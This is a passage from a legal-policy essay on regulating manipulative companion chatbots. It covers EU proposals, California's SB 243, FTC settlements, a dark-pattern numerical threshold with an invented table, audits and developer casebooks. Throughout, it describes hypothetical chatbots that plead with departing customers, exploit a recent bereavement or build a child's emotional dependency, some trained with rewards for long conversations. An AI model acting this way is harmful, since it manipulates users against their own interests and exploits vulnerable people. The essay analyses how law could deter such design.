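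The proposal combines a general ban with an annex of designs that are always unfair. The Commission could add designs to the annex by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. This partly answers Dickinson's objection that lists cannot keep up with new techniques, since adding an entry would not require a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but think it should cover the whole annex, not just the digital practices. However, the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, so a company accused of using a newly listed design could argue that the Commission had no authority to list it.

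Two of the proposal's definitions would help a woman whose chatbot pleads with her when she tries to cancel. Sibony and colleagues note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that the law protects, so she would not need to have pressed "keep my plan". American courts may find nothing to undo if she just let the subscription run. The definition of vulnerability would also include any misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, which might cover a recent bereavement but not ordinary loneliness.

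A court would still have to decide whether a company whose chatbot pleads with users is "operating" its interface in a manipulative way. Article 10 seems broad enough to cover this, but most of the case law that would carry over to it concerns advertisements, shops and screens.

Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) notes that this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, proposed by the Commission in September 2026, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of EU legislation. According to Eastmoney's Chinese news report *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act included a duty to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, and also covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong a conversation.

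Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. She advises EDRi, a digital rights group that campaigned for stronger protections. The book experiment gives her objection some support, because most of the chatbot's influence persisted despite both a warning and labels on the sponsored books. People may find it just as hard to switch off a feature they enjoy.

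The KIDS Act addresses chatbots directly but protects only minors. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they were small companies, monitor them afterward.

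Roeingh describes a companion chatbot that tells a child it missed her, promises that it will always be there and encourages her to come back whenever she feels misunderstood. Each message looks harmless, but over months she may come to depend on the chatbot. A judge who examined the transcript one reply at a time might find nothing wrong, so a duty to assess the whole design suits this harm better than a lawsuit over a particular reply.

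Article 14 would also stop chatbots from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. A chatbot that remembers a child's fears can deepen her attachment to it. The exception is meant for cases such as a child who mentioned suicide the day before, when a chatbot without that memory may miss a warning. Roeingh points out that the article does not expressly address how developers train their models. A developer might remove the memory and still reward long conversations during training.

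### American chatbot laws and the attempts to override them

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is an AI system if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement. The law therefore does little for adults who know they are talking to software but stay because its messages urge them not to leave.

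The law's remedy could be more useful than its duties. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. A legislature could attach the same remedy, which resembles the one Dickinson suggests, to a broad ban on manipulation and leave courts to define the term. But if a chatbot had pleaded with 100,000 departing customers to stay, its operator could owe $100 million for conduct that no court had yet ruled manipulative. The legislature could reduce that risk by capping total damages until an appeals court had ruled on the conduct.

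Congress has the power to override state AI laws and may use it on some of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at an override since then.

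A House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

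An override could also reach judge-made law, because federal rules sometimes displace private lawsuits, as they did in the airbag case. The best design claim against a chatbot that pleads with users concerns the reward its developer used in training. If Congress displaced state law on AI development, the developer might argue that this claim was displaced too. Congress could prevent that argument by expressly preserving ordinary claims for fraud, breach of contract and injury.

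### Settlements that work like precedent

The Federal Trade Commission can produce something like case law without a trial. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) studied the agency's privacy cases, nearly all of which had settled, and concluded that the settlements functioned much like common law, even though each one bound only the company that signed it. The agency published its complaints and orders, and privacy lawyers read them to work out what it would tolerate. The early cases mostly concerned companies that had broken promises in their own privacy policies. Later ones held companies to general standards, such as reasonable data security.

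The agency's case against Amazon is a good test of this thesis because it produced both a settlement and a judge's ruling. In June 2023 the agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their informed consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic. According to the complaint, the process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The agency relied partly on a 2010 statute that requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms before taking billing details and to provide a simple way to stop the charges.

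On September 17, 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had violated the statute by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. A trial on the remaining claims opened the following week, and within days Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to display a clear button for declining Prime and to let customers cancel easily, by the same method they used to sign up.

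That order gives the operator of a companion chatbot useful guidance. A customer who subscribed in the app should be able to cancel there, so making her answer twelve questions first looks risky. But Amazon settled before the jury could decide whether its cancellation process was "simple" enough for the statute, which is the question that matters most to her. The judge ruled only on the sequence in which Amazon disclosed terms and asked for payment details.

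Hurwitz raised the main objection to Solove and Hartzog's thesis in a 2016 article on the Federal Trade Commission's data security cases. Companies often settle to avoid expense and bad publicity, so no opponent tests the agency's reasoning and no judge has to agree with it. Companies that fought had mixed results. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the agency sue the hotel group Wyndham over weak data security. The court thought the agency's earlier complaints had helped warn companies, but that its settlement orders did little to explain what the law required. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the agency's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do.

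A change of leadership can also undo settlements. In 2024 the agency obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The agency set the order aside a year later, citing the new administration's AI policy. Courts also abandon precedents, but rarely within a year.

Formal rules would be more durable, but they are slow to make and easy to challenge. In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click to cancel" rule requiring companies to make canceling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions would have taken effect, because the agency had omitted a required economic analysis.

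For chatbots, the agency's power to investigate may be more useful than its settlements. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. It can demand these answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it can learn about training rewards and test results while the models are still in use. A private plaintiff usually has to file a lawsuit and defeat a motion to dismiss before getting such information. But other companies cannot learn what is lawful from an investigation unless the agency publishes its findings or brings a case.

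### A numerical limit

An experiment could supply the number that courts have no basis for choosing. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) told a representative sample of Americans that they were already enrolled in an identity theft protection plan. One group got a plain choice to accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as an "accept" button marked as recommended beside a vague "other options". A third faced aggressive ones, including screens they could not skip and a confusingly worded question.

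In the first group, 11.3% kept the plan, compared with 25.8% of those shown mild dark patterns and 41.9% of those shown aggressive ones. Raising the price from $2.99 to $8.99 a month made no significant difference. Only the aggressive designs provoked a backlash, but less educated people were more susceptible to the mild ones. In a later experiment on individual techniques, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while urging people to act immediately had no detectable effect.

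Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed that a design should be presumptively unlawful if it more than doubles the share of people who agree, compared with a neutral design. Courts use the same arithmetic in lawsuits over whether a drug caused a disease, but here it identifies an unlawful design instead of proving one person's loss. A regulator could set the limit once and apply it to every new model. A company could then test its chatbot before release, whereas drivers in Montana had no comparable way to find out whether they were obeying the speed law.

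Suppose a companion chatbot's operator compares two replies to customers who ask to cancel. Each reply goes to 10,000 customers, and another 10,000 get a neutral reply asking them to confirm. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Reply | Customers who stayed | Compared with neutral reply | More than doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Shall I cancel your plan now?" | 8% | – | – |
| Version 1: a truthful offer of a month at half price | 20% | 2.5 times | Yes |
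| Version 2: a plea that mentions a recent loss or worry | 15% | 1.9 times | No |

Judged only by the numbers, the discount fails the test and the plea passes. Luguri and Strahilevitz would say that the test applies only to dark patterns, and an honest discount is not one. That limit is sensible, but someone must then decide which replies are dark patterns before the test is useful.

The result also depends on which reply is treated as neutral. If the chatbot instead asked "Are you sure?" and 10% stayed, the plea would multiply the rate by only 1.5. If it canceled the plan at once and 5% changed their minds, the plea would triple the rate and be presumptively unlawful. Luguri and Strahilevitz acknowledge this difficulty and expect expert witnesses to argue about it. They suggest plain "yes" and "no" buttons of equal size as a neutral design for a screen, but a conversation has no equivalent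 that everyone would accept.

An average can hide what happens to the most vulnerable customers. Suppose 1,000 of the customers who received the plea had recently told the chatbot about a death in the family, and 400 of them stayed, as did 1,100 of the other 9,000. If 8% of each group would have stayed after the neutral reply, the plea multiplied the rate by five among the bereaved and by about 1.5 among everyone else. The overall figure would be 1.9, so the operator would still pass.

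The test is also too lenient on popular products. In an example from the working paper, 40% of consumers want a service and a manipulative design leads another 20% to buy it. The design passes because it raises sales by only half, even though a third of buyers bought because of it. No design could fail the test if more than half of consumers would have agreed anyway.

For these reasons Luguri and Strahilevitz would supplement the limit with a standard. A court would consider what the company intended or knew, whether the design worked especially well on vulnerable people, and the design's costs and benefits, including how many customers regretted their purchase. The measured effect would still matter but would not decide the case. If a plea worked on bereaved customers five times as well as a neutral reply, it would be hard to defend, especially if the operator had seen the figures.

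Luguri and Strahilevitz also suggest a way to deal with truthful emotional pressure, which the First Amendment may protect from fines. A court could let the customer cancel the agreement and recover her money without punishing the company for its speech. They see no constitutional problem with this. They may be too confident, since an order to refund money has some of the same effect as a fine, but refunds are easier to justify than penalties.

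### Audits

In the 2021 version of their article, Luguri and Strahilevitz put less weight on a numerical threshold and more on audits. An auditor can examine what a single ratio leaves out. For a companion chatbot, that would mean the operator's instructions, the rewards used in training, sample conversations and results for different groups of users. Audits could also happen before anyone complains, which would help where the most effective tactics leave few customers angry enough to sue.

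A regulator should choose the auditor, because an auditor that the company chooses and pays is likely to interpret unclear evidence in the company's favor. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements have often required companies to hire outside assessors for reviews every two years. Facebook hired PwC under one of these settlements, and PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively from 2015 to 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data.

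Auditors also need to know what counts as a failure. An audit that reports only that a company has a policy on manipulation will reveal little about its chatbot. Auditors could instead report how the chatbot behaves, for example that 15% of departing users received a plea to stay. A regulator or court would still have to decide whether that is too many, but the figure would come from someone with access to the system, and after a series of audits a regulator could set a limit based on what other companies had achieved.

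### Decided cases inside the developer

AI developers already write rules for their models, and some researchers want to add something like precedent. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to train a model on written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it under one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers, then has a model compare pairs of new answers under the principles and uses its judgments as the reward for further training. A principle such as "do not manipulate the user" can influence many thousands of training examples this way, but it is no clearer than the same words in a statute.

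In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed adding decided cases. Researchers collect difficult questions that people might ask an AI system, and experts identify the facts that should affect the answer. A language model then varies those facts to create new cases, and people judge which responses are appropriate. For a companion chatbot, they might reject a plea to a grieving customer but allow the same words in a breakup story that a user requested. In a third case, they might allow a truthful list of lost benefits if the customer had asked for one.

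Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a related method in *Case Law Grounding*. They gave people and language models earlier decisions on similar cases to consult before judging a new case, such as whether a community would find an online comment acceptable. Judgments made this way generally matched the community's own better than judgments based on written guidelines alone. The experiment supports using examples to clarify a vague principle, but it did not test whether a chatbot trained this way would stop manipulating its users.

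A developer that uses decided cases can, like a court, follow them in similar situations and distinguish them when the facts differ. Unlike a court, it already has the conversations, the instructions and the model itself, and it can correct a bad reply within days. It can also review harms that would never be worth a lawsuit, without waiting for someone to complain.

But the similarity is weak. A court follows an earlier ruling because the reasons for it apply again. Software often finds similar cases by comparing numerical representations of their texts, so it may match a breakup story to a real farewell because both mention love and leaving. If the developer instead trains the model on all the cases, nobody may be able to tell which of them influenced a given reply. The developer can also delete an inconvenient case without explanation, and no higher authority can prevent this.

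The developer also lacks a judge's independence. A company that earns money from renewals has a reason to classify an AI's pleading as warmth, and its own employees decide the cases. No lawyer argues for the customer, who probably does not know that a case about her kind of conversation exists. The company may never publish its reasons, which would prevent customers from challenging them and other developers from learning from them.

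Meta's Oversight Board, which has outside members, hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram and publishes its reasons. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not. A similar board for chatbots could hear from users' advocates as well as the developer and publish anonymized cases. Meta funds its board through a trust, which gives the members some protection, but the company still decides how much to contribute and which questions the board may consider.

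Courts could use a developer's casebook too. If a company had decided internally that pleading with grieving customers was manipulative, a plaintiff could use that decision to show what the company knew. If the company had published the decision and its chatbot pleaded anyway, customers might claim that the company had misled them, much as the Federal Trade Commission's early privacy cases relied on broken promises in companies' own policies. That would give public commitments some legal force, but also give cautious developers a reason to keep their cases secret or write their principles vaguely. A legislature could counter this by requiring publication and protecting companies that had followed their published cases in good faith.
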